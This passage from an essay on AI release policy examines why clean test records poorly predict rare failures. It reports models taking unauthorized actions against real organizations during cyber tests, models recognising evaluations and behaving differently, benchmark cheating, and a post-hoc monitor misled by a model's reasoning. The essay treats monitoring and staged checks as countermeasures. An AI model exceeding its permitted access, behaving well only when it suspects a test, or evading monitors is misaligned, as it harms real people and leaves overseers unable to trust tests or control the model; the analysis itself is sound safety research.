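The formula also shows how quickly a regulator could raise a cap if it relied only on clean results. Suppose the regulator allows a stage only if the upper bound on the failure rate implies at most one expected serious failure. After n clean tasks, the next stage can have n/3 tasks. If that stage is clean too, the total is 4n/3, so each stage can be only a third larger than the one before. After 3,000 clean laboratory trials, the first stage could have 1,000 tasks. The regulator would then have to raise the cap about 48 times, with no serious failures, to reach a stage of a billion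 tasks.

Developers widen access much faster than this, so for rare and serious failures they must be relying on something besides a clean record, such as safeguards or an understanding of how the model works.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI models being tested acted on real systems outside the test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real organizations. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

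Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents together. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls the incident serious but reports finding no real-world harm.

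These models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released versions, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Like the Hugging Face breach, though, the incidents pose a difficulty for staged release because they happened outside any release stage. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

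Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed a risk of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated and had no solution within its scope. When Anthropic built simulated versions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The automated tester was trying to provoke the model, so the rate would probably be lower under ordinary conditions.

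A model's failure rate can therefore range from a few in 141,006 runs to most runs, depending on the situation. The failures also came in clusters. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, and four of those were repeats of one exercise in which the model attacked the same target. This undermines the assumption that trials are independent. If a developer puts a model through 100 situations 100 times each and sees no failures, but the model always behaves the same way in the same situation, the 10,000 runs count as only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%.

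### Models that suspect a test

The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to disclose that it has detected a test.

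Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. By its measure, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

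The direction seems to vary. In one test, adding a line to tell Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) likewise reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it.

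Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about a test may therefore affect its behavior more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

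In the escapes from testing, suspicion of a test also accompanied worse behavior. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the UK test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This is sound advice because a released model could mistake a real hospital or bank for a simulated one.

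Test awareness weakens the evidence most if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests and never fails in those, only 6,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. A developer could make up for that with more trials, but not if the model recognizes every test of a particular hazard, such as resisting shutdown, because none of those trials would be informative. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Claude Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, and most often in scenarios about loss of control, including shutdown.

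Wide release also weakens the assumption that failures in use are independent. All copies of a model share the same weights, so one unusual trigger, such as a news event or a new kind of prompt, could make many of them fail together. An average of ten failures a day over a year could mean ten separate incidents every day, or 3,650 on a single day. Emergency services could probably cope with ten a day but perhaps not with 3,650 at once. A small trial that ended before the trigger appeared would reveal neither pattern.

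### Can monitoring replace prediction?

One way developers partly address these problems is by making tests more like real use. OpenAI replays real past conversations with a new model before release, which seems to significantly reduce the model's awareness that it is being tested. But the method covers only risks that occur above a certain frequency in current use, so it is least helpful for rare disasters.

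Another answer is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a deceptive model could appear harmless in tests. Wasil and colleagues suggest a demanding check on the tools used to inspect those internals. Developers would train some models to follow instructions and others to disregard them when nobody seems to be watching. The tools would have to tell the two kinds apart when their outputs are identical. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from such tools that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

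The most promising reply is to monitor the model during use. If a monitor can stop each failure before it does harm, the developer has less need to predict how often the model will fail. Evidence about a monitor is also much easier to gather, because testers can stage failures instead of waiting for them. If a monitor catches all of 300 staged failures, its miss rate is probably below 1%. If the model's failure rate is also below 1 in 10,000, the rate of uncaught failures would be roughly 1 in a million. Showing that directly would take 3 million trials without an uncaught failure.

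This multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's failures, and Anthropic found a case where they were closely related. One of its monitors, which reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behavior reliably.

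Several different monitors are safer than one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system, from probes of a model's internal activity to human responders. But the evidence that monitors depend on may be getting worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor a model and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

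A monitor that works at one stage of approval may fail at the next, or after an update. A regulator could require the developer to repeat the simulated attempts that the monitor is meant to catch every few months, with outsiders choosing them, and reduce access if the monitor began to miss them. The developer would then have to keep proving its case while the model was in use, and the regulator could act on a failed check without first showing that the model had harmed someone.
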